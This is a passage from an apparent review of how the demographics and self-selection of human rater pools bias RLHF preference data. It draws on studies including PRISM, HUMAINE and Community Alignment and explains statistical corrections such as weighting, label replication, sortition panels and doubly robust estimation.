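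In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people each write a prompt for language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and then chose the better one or declared a tie. Raters for Community Alignment, released in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), picked their favourite of four responses.

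| | PRISM | HUMAINE | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 23,404 in the US and UK | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Recruited through | Prolific | Prolific | A data-labelling platform |
| Hourly pay | £9 | £9 | $28–90 |
| Judgements | 68,371 scored responses | 119,890 verdicts | 233,319 comparisons |
| Balanced on | Age, gender and ethnicity in its British and American samples | Age, ethnicity and politics | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 of the raters |

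The three newer pools are large by the standards of the field. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in Anthropic's public dataset from 2022. But everyone in the newer pools had already joined a platform that pays for such work, so researchers can use the datasets to compare young members with old ones, but not members with people who never joined.

### Different raters, different winners

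Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by how often each beat the others, then recalculated the ranking for raters from one region at a time. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American raters, Meta's Llama 2 7B fell seven among raters in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among raters in Africa.

These examples come from 147 combinations of model and region, and some of the movement is due to chance. At least 600 of the 1,500 participants were in the British and American samples, so the other five regions averaged at most 180 people each. Repeated random samples of 100 participants did not clearly separate the ten leading models. When models are this close, one in the middle of the ranking can move several places even if people's tastes don't really differ.

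Model rankings also changed with the topic of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well when participants raised something controversial but not when they could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Topics also differed between groups of participants. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Of the links between traits and topics that the researchers tested, 11 percent were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1 percent. The researchers balanced the types of conversation before ranking the models, which removes part of this effect, but a regional difference in rankings can still reflect what people asked about as well as which models they preferred.

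PRISM's ranking also differs from Arena's. Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to Arena's votes and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while Zephyr 7B did significantly better. This is close to a comparison of a self-selected pool with a balanced one, but Arena's visitors brought more coding and other practical tasks, while PRISM's instructions encouraged people to discuss values and controversies. The researchers list the topics, the mix of people and the incentives as possible causes, and the data can't separate their effects.

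HUMAINE has newer models and far more raters. Petrova and colleagues recruited raters for 22 overlapping groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Raters judged each conversation on five qualities, so the 119,890 judgements come from about one conversation per participant, and no small group of very active raters could dominate the results. Their statistical model gives each AI model an overall score, plus separate adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weight these adjustments to match census figures.

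Raters differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so the age groups still mostly agreed.

The ranks of some individual models shifted more. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries. A developer whose raters were mostly young could therefore have picked a different winner. This is realistic, because the InstructGPT contractors seem to have been mostly young.

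Rank changes exaggerate small differences in quality, and many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The three researchers also work for Prolific, which sells access to participants selected by demographic group and so benefits if demographics matter. They published the data, so others can check the result. The gap between younger and older Prolific members may also differ from the gap in the public, because 70-year-olds who do paid tasks online are probably less typical of their age group than 25-year-olds who do.

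### Letting one group choose for everyone

A change in rankings matters only if people end up with a model they like less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew a group of raters from PRISM's American sample, found the model with the highest average rating in that group, and calculated how well it suited the whole sample. They repeated this many times, with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people drawn from the whole sample and groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. They did the same with the British sample.

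Larger groups drawn from the whole sample generally chose better models. Restricting the group to one kind of person tended to make people outside it worse off. When 100 American men chose, the results for the whole American sample were worse than when 100 people of both sexes did. For any given level of satisfaction, the all-male groups' choices were at least as likely to fall short of it.

When 100 white Americans chose the model, average satisfaction across the whole sample was slightly higher than when 100 representative Americans chose, but satisfaction among non-white people was lower. One possible explanation is that opinions within the white groups varied less, so their average more reliably identified the model that the white majority preferred. With only 100 people, reducing random error can outweigh a small bias.

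No model was a participant's favourite more than 45 percent of the time it appeared among the four answers, so even the best choice left most people preferring another. Choosing better raters can change which people are disappointed, but many will be disappointed as long as everyone gets the same model.

In the PRISM experiment, groups could only pick one of 21 finished models, which is more like choosing from a leaderboard than training a reward model. Training can amplify a skew in the raters' preferences, so it could harm excluded groups more, but PRISM doesn't test this.

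### Similar responses hide disagreement

Raters can compare only the responses they are shown, so two very different pools may make the same choices if those responses all express similar values. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this limits what can be learned from preference data.

YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the four to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal freedom versus economic and physical security. In every country, participants' choices varied widely on both contrasts.

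When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their responses leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. These values matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. When four responses were drawn from one model in the usual way, the set included a response expressing traditional values 15 percent of the time on average. The figure rose to 60 percent when the researchers asked a model to write four responses that represent diverse values.

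They then tested whether this affected training, using a judge based on GPT-4o in place of human raters. The judge consistently picked whichever response better expressed a given value, such as tradition. Models trained on its choices among ordinary responses to PRISM's prompts barely moved towards that value and beat the original model only about half the time. Models trained on its choices among deliberately varied responses beat the original about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

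Studies that use ordinary responses may therefore underestimate how much two pools disagree. PRISM narrowed the range of responses further by telling every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, to keep length from affecting the scores. The YouGov survey probably overstates how often people would disagree about what a chatbot normally writes, because its responses were prepared to divide them.

### Studies that found small demographic gaps

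Some evidence suggests that the mix of raters matters less. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters, most of them in the United States and England. The raters read short dilemmas, such as whether a manager should hide her fear of layoffs from her team, and chose the better of two actions. One action always showed more of a particular trait, such as empathy or assertiveness. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas.

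Demographic groups chose the trait-showing action at nearly the same rates. For empathy, the rate was 42 percent among both American and English raters, 41 percent among women and 43 percent among men. The rates for impulsiveness and assertiveness were similarly close. One of the larger gaps was between age groups on empathy, where the rate was 47 percent among raters aged 18 to 34 and 41 or 42 percent in the older groups. This gap is about three standard errors if every judgement is independent, but fewer in practice because each rater made about 40 judgements.

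A gap of this size would affect few practical decisions. If raters under 35 make up 75 percent of a pool but only 30 percent of the target population, and their rate is 5 points higher than everyone else's, the pool's average is off by 2.25 points. That error would still limit the pool's bias-adjusted effective sample size to about 480 random respondents, however many raters it has.

But these averages cover hundreds of dilemmas for each trait, so differences can cancel out. Suppose young raters were 20 points more likely than older ones to choose the empathetic action in dilemmas about work and 20 points less likely in dilemmas about family. With equal numbers of work and family dilemmas, the two age groups would have identical averages despite differing by 20 points on both kinds. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it could still make large errors on particular kinds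 of prompt even when the overall rates are similar.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with people's opinions. Each model scored every possible answer to multiple-choice questions drawn from American opinion surveys and PRISM. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the percentages of people who gave each answer, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Agreement with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models. Agreement varied much more between models than between demographic groups.

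This is weaker evidence against the importance of raters than it first appears. The seven reward models had different training data, and hence different raters, so part of the difference between models could come from their rater pools. The measure also depends on how far apart a model's scores are, because widely spaced scores put nearly all of the percentage on one answer, while closely spaced scores divide it almost evenly. Two models that rank every answer in the same order can therefore differ greatly in measured agreement.

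On the American survey questions, the order of demographic groups by agreement was also similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was highest with people from the South and people with less formal education. Elle treats this as a consistent social bias. Another possibility is that these groups' answers were more evenly spread, which would bring them closer to any reward model whose percentages were also fairly even.

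In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of PRISM responses to the same prompt and checked whether each of nine reward models preferred the response that the participant had scored higher. For each trait, they then calculated the gap between the highest and lowest agreement rates among groups.

| Trait | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, across nine reward models (points) |
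|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 |

The gaps for religion are large, but comparing only the highest and lowest groups tends to produce larger gaps for traits with many small groups, since a small group can land far from the average by chance. The significance tests probably also overstate the evidence, because standard tests treat several choices by one participant as if they came from different people. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a group may have lower agreement because its members asked harder questions. The results for gender are the most reassuring, since the differences were statistically significant for only four of the nine models.

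The ordering also differs from HUMAINE's, where age mattered more than ethnicity. HUMAINE measured which AI models people liked, while Li and colleagues measured how well reward models predicted people's choices, so the two results don't contradict each other. HUMAINE also didn't separate raters by religion, and which trait divides people most depends partly on which traits the researchers recorded.

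### Why small demographic gaps don't show a small ρ

Demographic traits are poor predictors of how a particular person will judge a text. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) compared language models trained to predict individual annotators' ratings and reports that they usually did better when given the annotator's identity than when given only demographic traits. Adding the traits to the identity brought no further improvement. Where traits did seem to help, this was because an unusual combination of them identified one person.

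This means that most disagreement is within demographic groups, so balancing a sample by age and gender does not address it. It could also mean that the make-up of a pool hardly matters, because people of every age and background have similar tastes on average. But if people's tastes affect whether they become raters, the pool can be badly skewed even when its demographic groups agree perfectly on average.

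Suppose a fifth of men and a fifth of women are AI enthusiasts. Among both sexes, 70 percent of enthusiasts and 45 percent of everyone else prefer response A, so the public is evenly split. If enthusiasts are four times as likely to become raters, they make up half of the pool, and 57.5 percent of the pool prefers A. A researcher who compared male and female raters would find no difference, because both groups overstate the public's support for A by the same 7.5 points.

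In this invented example, 10,000 raters come from a country of 250 million adults, and the data defect correlation ρ is about 0.001, which is large when the maximum possible value is 0.0063. However many comparisons the pool supplies, it can never be more informative than a random sample of 44 respondents. The example shows why a small gap between recorded groups reveals little about ρ. Comparing groups within the pool provides no data on the people outside it.

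Familiarity with AI may be such a trait. In PRISM's survey, 84 percent of participants said they had used a language model, either directly or inside another product. Six months earlier, about 15 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The figures are not directly comparable, since PRISM asked a broader question of people in many countries. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people on a research platform were more familiar with AI than the public was, including people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

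### Unstable answers and genuine disagreement

A different explanation for misleading preference data is that raters' answers are unreliable, whoever the raters are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues present this view in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on survey research that began with the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same policy question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents had no settled opinion and answered because someone had asked.

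Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several ways a recorded choice can mislead. A rater asked to score a routine greeting may have no preference about it. On an unfamiliar moral question, she may form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Or she may have a firm preference about something other than what the developer meant, for instance if she takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer meant informative. Asking the same question twice, changing its wording or reversing the order of the responses can expose the first two problems but not the third, because she will misread the question the same way each time.

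The researchers studied annotator inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results in a particular direction instead of adding harmless noise.

The 18.6 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would change if the same number of annotators were removed at random. Random removal can easily change the result of a close vote. If five annotators split three to two, removing two at random reverses the majority 30 percent of the time. The shift in average ratings is harder to attribute to chance if it is mostly in one direction. Neither figure shows that the remaining annotators' views are closer to the public's.

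Removing inconsistent raters is also a form of selection, so the experiment can equally be read as evidence that the choice of pool matters. Whether the removal improves the data depends on the target population. Some members of the public have no stable view on whether a response is harmful, and a developer has to decide whether to average over everyone or only over people who have a view. Dropping the undecided may be sensible, but the average then no longer represents the public as a whole.

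Pure guessing and random label errors pull a result towards an even split but don't change which response wins. Biased selection and systematic errors, such as favouring whichever response comes first, can reverse the result.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an effect of stressful work that would be another systematic error. A worker who has spent weeks labelling disturbing material might begin to favour warm, reassuring responses. If her colleagues work under the same conditions, their preferences may all shift in the same way, and the usual check for agreement between raters would not reveal the shift. Recruiting different people would not solve this problem, because a random sample of the public would show the same shift if it did the same job.

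The idea is plausible, but its proponents have so far offered only predictions and a plan for auditing models, with no measured effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot responses. Some workers may do both jobs for the same supplier, which is one way the effect could reach preference data.

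Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, provide evidence that much disagreement is real. They examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair.

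| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters disagreed more often because of differences of taste or unclear prompts than because some of them might have missed an error. MultiPref also had many disagreements about refusals, including pairs in which both responses refused in different ways. These categories suggest that a pool with different tastes would have chosen different winners, at least for many of the closely contested pairs.

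The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts instead of asking the raters, so the categories are their own interpretations. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length or formatting, so someone looking for a reason raters might disagree can usually find one. To check their consistency, three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, and they agreed only moderately. Having the original raters judge the same pairs again would have been a stronger test, since raters with real preferences would mostly repeat their choices, unlike those who had guessed.

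Length is the most common cause in both datasets, and PRISM's limit of 50 words largely removed it. PRISM's groups might have differed more, or in other ways, if the models had been allowed to write long answers. A sample that matches the census on age and ethnicity may not reflect how many people like bullet points.

A preference dataset can have both unreliable answers and biased selection, which require different tests. Researchers can check reliability by asking the same raters again, but to detect selection bias they need to compare those raters with people recruited in another way. For example, a pool made up entirely of AI enthusiasts with firm opinions could answer consistently and still misrepresent the wider population.

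### The missing comparison with a random sample

None of these studies compares the raters behind a commercial preference dataset with a probability sample, in which a random draw gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection. PRISM and HUMAINE began with Prolific's members and balanced them afterwards. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared screened and unscreened contractors, but both groups came from the same two suppliers.

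Zhang and colleagues had the most promising materials, with hired annotators and a separate national survey in the same five countries, but they used the survey to compare people with language models rather than to benchmark the annotators. It would have been an imperfect benchmark anyway. YouGov made the samples representative by matching them to each country on traits such as age, gender, education and region, and similar matching did not remove the bias against Donald Trump from its 2024 election survey.

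A direct comparison of rater pools would not need to be large. If 2,000 randomly selected adults each judged 20 pairs from a set of 100, every pair would receive 400 judgements, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A company could give the same pairs and instructions to its usual raters and count how often the two groups' majorities differed. Persuading most of the selected adults to take part would be harder, and those who declined might again be the people least interested in AI.

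## Correcting for an unrepresentative rater pool

Before correcting a rater pool, a developer has to decide whose preferences the data should represent. In the two-group example, 53 percent of the population prefers response A but only 42.8 percent of the pool does. The pool's figure can still be correct if the developer wants the data to represent the average request for advice instead of the average person.

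### Whose judgement the data should show

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that the developer has reason to follow their decision because of who they are, even if it disagrees.

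| Role of the raters | Who should rate | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | People who judge as the developer would | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Is this advice on a medicine's dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know those views well | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? |
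| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | Should the model say who won the 2020 American election, or refuse to answer? |

A representative sample is the wrong goal in the first two cases. If a company has a rule against giving financial advice, a rater who ignores the rule adds errors to the data, however typical her opinions are. A random sample of adults would measure what the public believes about the medicine's dose. Meng's identity could still apply to the second case if the target population were, say, all pharmacists, but the sampling fraction and the data defect correlation would refer to pharmacists.

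Questions of fact may still call for a varied pool. Coyne argues that people in different circumstances notice different harms, so a developer looking for possible harms may need raters from many groups, though not necessarily in proportion to each group's share of the population.

Coyne classifies OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Selecting contractors who agreed with the researchers makes sense for that purpose, but would defeat the aim of learning what a community thinks. Coyne also warns that a company can appear to pass responsibility to its raters by advertising their independent judgement while still controlling who they are and how they judge.

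Some of Coyne's assignments are debatable. He leaves style mostly to developers because they have a right to decide how their products respond. But length and formatting are among the most common reasons raters disagree, and a developer who wants to know which style customers like needs evidence about customers. Coyne allows for such mixed cases. Giving raters authority is harder in practice, because developers would have to agree to be bound by the raters' decisions, and he finds that they seldom do so explicitly. A group selected by lot also loses much of its claim to authority if most of those selected decline to take part.

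He mainly recommends splitting rating into separate tasks, each with suitable raters, instead of asking one pool which response is better overall. That costs more, and the developer has to decide how much each task counts in the final reward. The remaining methods are for tasks where the target is a population's average preference.

### Weighting the raters

Post-stratification means reweighting groups in a sample so that their shares match known shares in the target population. Each rater's weight is her group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the two-group example, the first group makes up half of the population and a fifth of the pool, so its weight is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The second group's weight is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A's weighted share is

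0.2 × 2.5 × 70 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 36 = 53 percent,

which is the true figure. To use the weights in a reward model, an engineer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the log-likelihood by the rater's weight. The fitted probability then equals the weighted share, and the score gap between A and B moves from −0.29 to the correct +0.12.

Meng extended his identity to weighted averages by replacing the indicator R with R multiplied by the weight. The same algebra gives

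error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ.

Here ρ_w is the correlation across the population between the answer and the weighted indicator, which equals the weight for raters and zero for everyone else. CV is the standard deviation of the raters' weights divided by their mean. If all the weights are equal, CV is zero and the formula reduces to the original identity.

Weighting can therefore shrink the correlation, which is its purpose, but uneven weights always enlarge the middle factor. In the example, the weights average 1 and CV² is 0.5625. By Leslie Kish's formula, a pool of 1,000 raters then has about as much random error as 1,000/1.5625, or 640, equally weighted raters. Losing about a third of the sample's precision is worthwhile here, because the unweighted pool was only as accurate as about 24 random respondents.

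The correction worked because the raters in each group thought like the rest of their group. Now suppose that 70 percent of the first group still prefers A but only 60 percent of its raters do, perhaps because the members who enjoy rating chatbots have different tastes. The unweighted share is 40.8 percent. The weighted share is

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 36 = 48 percent,

which still has the wrong winner. With 1,000 raters from 250 million adults, weighting reduces the size of the correlation by two thirds, from 0.00049 to 0.00016, but it raises the middle factor by a quarter. The error falls from 12.2 points to 5. The weighted data can never be worth more than about 100 random respondents. If the developer then trains a language model with a penalty weight of 0.1, starting from an even split between A and B, it will give A 31 percent of the time instead of 77.

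Weighting can even increase the error. If only 30 percent of the first group's raters preferred A, the unweighted share would be 34.8 percent and the weighted share 33 percent, further from the true 53 percent. Researchers could not detect this from the weighted data, because the groups' shares would match the population, as the shares by education did in the Census Bureau's inaccurate vaccination survey.

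The choice of traits therefore matters more than how many are used. Weighting on a trait reduces bias only if the trait is related to both participation and the answer. In the earlier example, where AI enthusiasts are a fifth of the population and half of the pool, weighting by sex changes nothing. Weighting enthusiasts by 0.4 and everyone else by 1.6 restores the even split. The 10,000 raters are then as informative as about 7,400 random respondents, up from 44. To apply these weights, a developer would need to ask raters how they use AI, in the same words as a good national survey, and most preference datasets do not include that information.

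Analysts can also weight each person by the inverse of their estimated chance of taking part, so someone with a 1 percent chance gets ten times the weight of someone with a 10 percent chance. Meng points out that the result is very sensitive to errors in these estimates, because one person with a tiny estimated chance can dominate it. Statisticians cap extreme weights to prevent this, but capping brings back some of the bias. Meng thinks weighting often reduces the error but has almost no chance of bringing the correlation down to the level of random sampling in a large population.

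The engineer gives each rater one weight for all prompts, but the data defect correlation differs from prompt to prompt. Weights based on age may correct the skew in answers about slang without reducing it in answers about religion.

Weights can also apply to responses. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding near-copies of a response to the data can distort the scores of other responses, and they propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. This corrects for an unbalanced set of responses but leaves the mix of raters unchanged.

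### Copying labels from under-represented groups

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) weight the data by copying labels, a method called population-aligned instance replication (PAIR). They calculate post-stratification weights, multiply them by a constant that brings them close to whole numbers, round them, and include each label as many times as its rounded weight. In the two-group example, multiplying the weights 2.5 and 0.625 by 1.6 gives 4 and 1, so each comparison from the first group would appear four times.

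They tested the method on 3,000 tweets, each with 12 judgements on whether it was offensive, and simulated two types of annotator. The types were equally common in the population, but one was between 5 and 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount. The balanced dataset had six judgements of each type per tweet. The unbalanced dataset had six from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, and the corrected dataset included those three twice. They trained a text classifier on each dataset.

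With the unbalanced data, the classifier's predicted probabilities moved further from the population's as the two types differed more. They were about as accurate with the copied labels as with the balanced data. But the F1 score, which measures accuracy using only the final yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between datasets, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. This matters for reward models because optimisation can magnify a small error in a predicted preference.

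Copying gave no clear gain on hate speech, which annotators reported in only 16.7 percent of cases. It did seem to help with both hate speech and offensive language on tweets that had closely divided the original annotators.

These results confirm that the correction works when its main assumption is true. The simulated annotators differed only by type, and the three copied judgements came from the same distribution as the missing ones. The simulation therefore ruled out untypical raters within a group, which cause weighting to fail and could have caused this method to fail too. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators are more complicated. They also studied yes/no labels on tweets, so applying their results to comparisons of AI responses is an inference.

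Duplicating comparisons to apply weights adds no information. In the two-group example, 1,000 comparisons would become 1,600 rows, and software that treats the rows as independent would overstate the precision by using a sample size of 1,600 when the effective sample size is about 640. An engineer who applies the weights directly avoids the larger file but still has to calculate the uncertainty correctly.

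### Quotas and panels drawn by lot

A developer can instead control who rates. With quotas, recruiters stop accepting people from a group once its quota is full. To get 500 raters from each of the two groups, they would need to invite four times as many people from the first group as from the second, because people in the first group are a quarter as likely to answer. The developer then needs no weights and keeps the precision of all 1,000 raters. But the people who accept may still differ from the rest of their group, as in the matched election survey that Chooi analysed. In that case, the quota sample in the two-group example would also give A 48 percent.

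Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply quotas to a finished dataset. They use sortition, the method of choosing a citizens' assembly by lot, to draw a panel from the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons. The panel had to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each category within a tenth of its target share. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

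Many panels satisfy the quotas, so the algorithm has to choose between them fairly. It sets each panel's probability so that the person least likely to be picked has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. Two people with the same recorded traits get the same chance.

The researchers trained versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, on different parts of PRISM by direct preference optimisation. They evaluated these models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

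| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.49 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| All of PRISM, weighted by each rater's chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's own representative American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| One panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |

The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on all of PRISM in 61.8 percent of direct comparisons, although it had a tenth of the data. The weighted version beat the unweighted one in only 52.0 percent. The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

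The panel's advantage probably comes mostly from something other than representativeness, although Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produce models closer to the public's values. They prove that training on the weighted data has the same objective as training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the cause, the two models should have improved by similar amounts, but the panel-trained model improved much more.

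Repetition may explain the result. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's comparisons came up about 20 times each and those in the full dataset only twice. The models' ranking did not change when the researchers retrained the panel model with fewer steps, but its comparisons still came up about 12 times each. Luck is another possible explanation, since the researchers drew only one panel and their confidence intervals do not include the variation between panels. Training on several random groups of 145 raters, chosen without quotas, would show how much the quotas contributed.

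The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, with only 56 of its 145 members drawn from PRISM's American participants, yet it did better than the all-American sample. The small gain from weighting could also have come from counting every rater equally, since the unweighted version gave more influence to people with more comparisons. The study shows that the choice of raters changes what a model learns, but it is weak evidence that matching the census caused the improvement.

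If the quotas matter, weighting usually wastes less data than drawing a balanced panel from a finished pool. In the two-group example, a balanced panel could include at most 200 raters from each group, or 400 of the 1,000, while weighting all 1,000 gives the precision of 640 raters.

### Discarding answers to offset a known skew

When a researcher knows roughly how participation depends on the answer itself, Meng suggests randomly discarding some of the over-represented answers. In his example, 60 percent of respondents say yes, and in a similar earlier survey, people who would say yes were 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as everyone else. If that ratio still holds, the true share is 50 percent, and keeping two thirds of the yes answers and all of the others would correct the estimate exactly.

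The ratio may have changed, so Meng supposes it could lie anywhere between 1.2 and 1.8. His condition implies that keeping 70 percent of the yes answers reduces the error throughout that range.

| True participation ratio | True share (%) | Error before (points) | Error after keeping 70% of yes answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55.6 | +4.4 | −4.3 |
| 1.5 | 50.0 | +10.0 | +1.2 |
| 1.8 | 45.5 | +14.5 | +5.8 |

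The result is a smaller dataset that people can analyse without weights. Meng offers the idea for discussion and says it needs careful study before general use. It would be hard to use with preference data, because a subsample that corrects the answers to one prompt can distort the answers to another. A developer might use it for a single recurring quality, such as length. If there were good evidence that people who like long responses were more likely to rate, the developer could discard some of the comparisons in which the rater chose the longer response.

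### Adding a small random sample

A small random sample can help even if its members never judge an AI response. Suppose that the pool has both answers and traits, and the random sample has only traits. An analyst can learn from the pool how the answer depends on traits, predict the answer for every member of the random sample, and average the predictions. Alternatively, she can compare the two samples' traits to estimate who is likely to join the pool, and weight the raters accordingly. A "doubly robust" estimate combines the two:

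estimate = average prediction in the random sample + weighted average of (answer − prediction) in the pool.

The estimate is correct if either the predictions or the weights are right. In the two-group example, suppose an analyst wrongly predicts 42.8 percent for everyone. The first term is then 42.8, but with correct weights the second is 53 − 42.8, or 10.2, and the total is 53. If she correctly predicts 70 and 36 percent for the two groups but forgets the weights, the first term is 53 and the second is zero.

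Meng uses the same covariance that appears in his identity to explain why either good weights or good predictions are enough. The remaining error depends on the covariance between the weighted indicator and the prediction error, which is zero if either quantity is constant. Good weights make the weighted indicator constant on average, and good predictions do the same for the prediction error.

*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) reports a simulation in which the raw average was about 28 percent too high. When the prediction model was wrong, using predictions alone left the estimate about 24.5 percent too high, while the doubly robust estimate was within about 0.1 percent of the truth. The simulation satisfied the assumption that selection depends only on recorded traits. If the first group's raters are atypical in ways that nobody recorded, both halves of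 the formula fail and the estimate is again 48 percent.

The random sample can reveal that failure only if its members judge the same pairs of responses as the pool. Suppose 400 random adults judge a pair, and the developer also has 100,000 ratings of it, each from a different person, with a bias of 5 points. Merging the two would leave nearly all the bias, because the random adults supply only 0.4 percent of the answers. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. Here the pool is about as accurate as 100 random respondents, so the most accurate combination gives one fifth of the weight to the pool and four fifths to the random sample. The combined estimate is as accurate as one from 500 random respondents.

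That calculation requires the size of the bias, which the developer can only estimate from the gap between the two samples. With 400 random adults, that estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the large pool adds little for a single contested pair. It is more useful for training a reward model on the many prompts that the random adults never judged. The developer can use the random sample to identify which kinds of prompt need correction.

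Random samples also have nonresponse. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025) adjusts the combined estimates for this by multiplying each person's chance of selection by the share of their group that responded. This assumes that everyone in a group is equally likely to respond, which is the same kind of assumption behind weighting the rater pool. It may do less damage in the survey, since a well-run survey can persuade many more people to answer than a rating platform attracts.

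### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without assuming anything about nonrespondents, an analyst can calculate the share of the population that prefers A twice, first as if all nonrespondents preferred A and then as if none did. The true share lies between the two results. If the pool covers 0.01 percent of the population, that could be almost anything between 0 and 100 percent. The range is narrow enough to be useful when there are few nonrespondents.

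For example, half of a random sample might answer at first, and 60 percent of them prefer A. Interviewers then draw a random subset of the people who did not answer and pursue them with calls, visits and higher pay. They reach 80 percent of this subset, of whom 54 percent prefer A. The answers now represent 90 percent of the population. A's true share is at least 51.6 percent, if nobody in the remaining 10 percent prefers it, and at most 61.6 percent, if everybody does. Apart from random error, a majority therefore prefers A whatever the people who never answered think.

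Sensitivity analysis asks how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion. For comparisons, this takes a simple form. Let r be the participation rate of A's supporters divided by that of B's supporters. The odds of A in the pool are the true odds multiplied by r, and the fitted score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so

gap in the pool = true gap + ln(r).

This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula and is not a published result about rater pools. In the two-group example, B leads by 0.29 points in the pool. A would lead in the full population if B's supporters were more than 1.34 times as likely to take part as A's, and in fact they were 1.5 times as likely. If B led by two points in the pool, it would also lead in the full population at any ratio up to 7.4.

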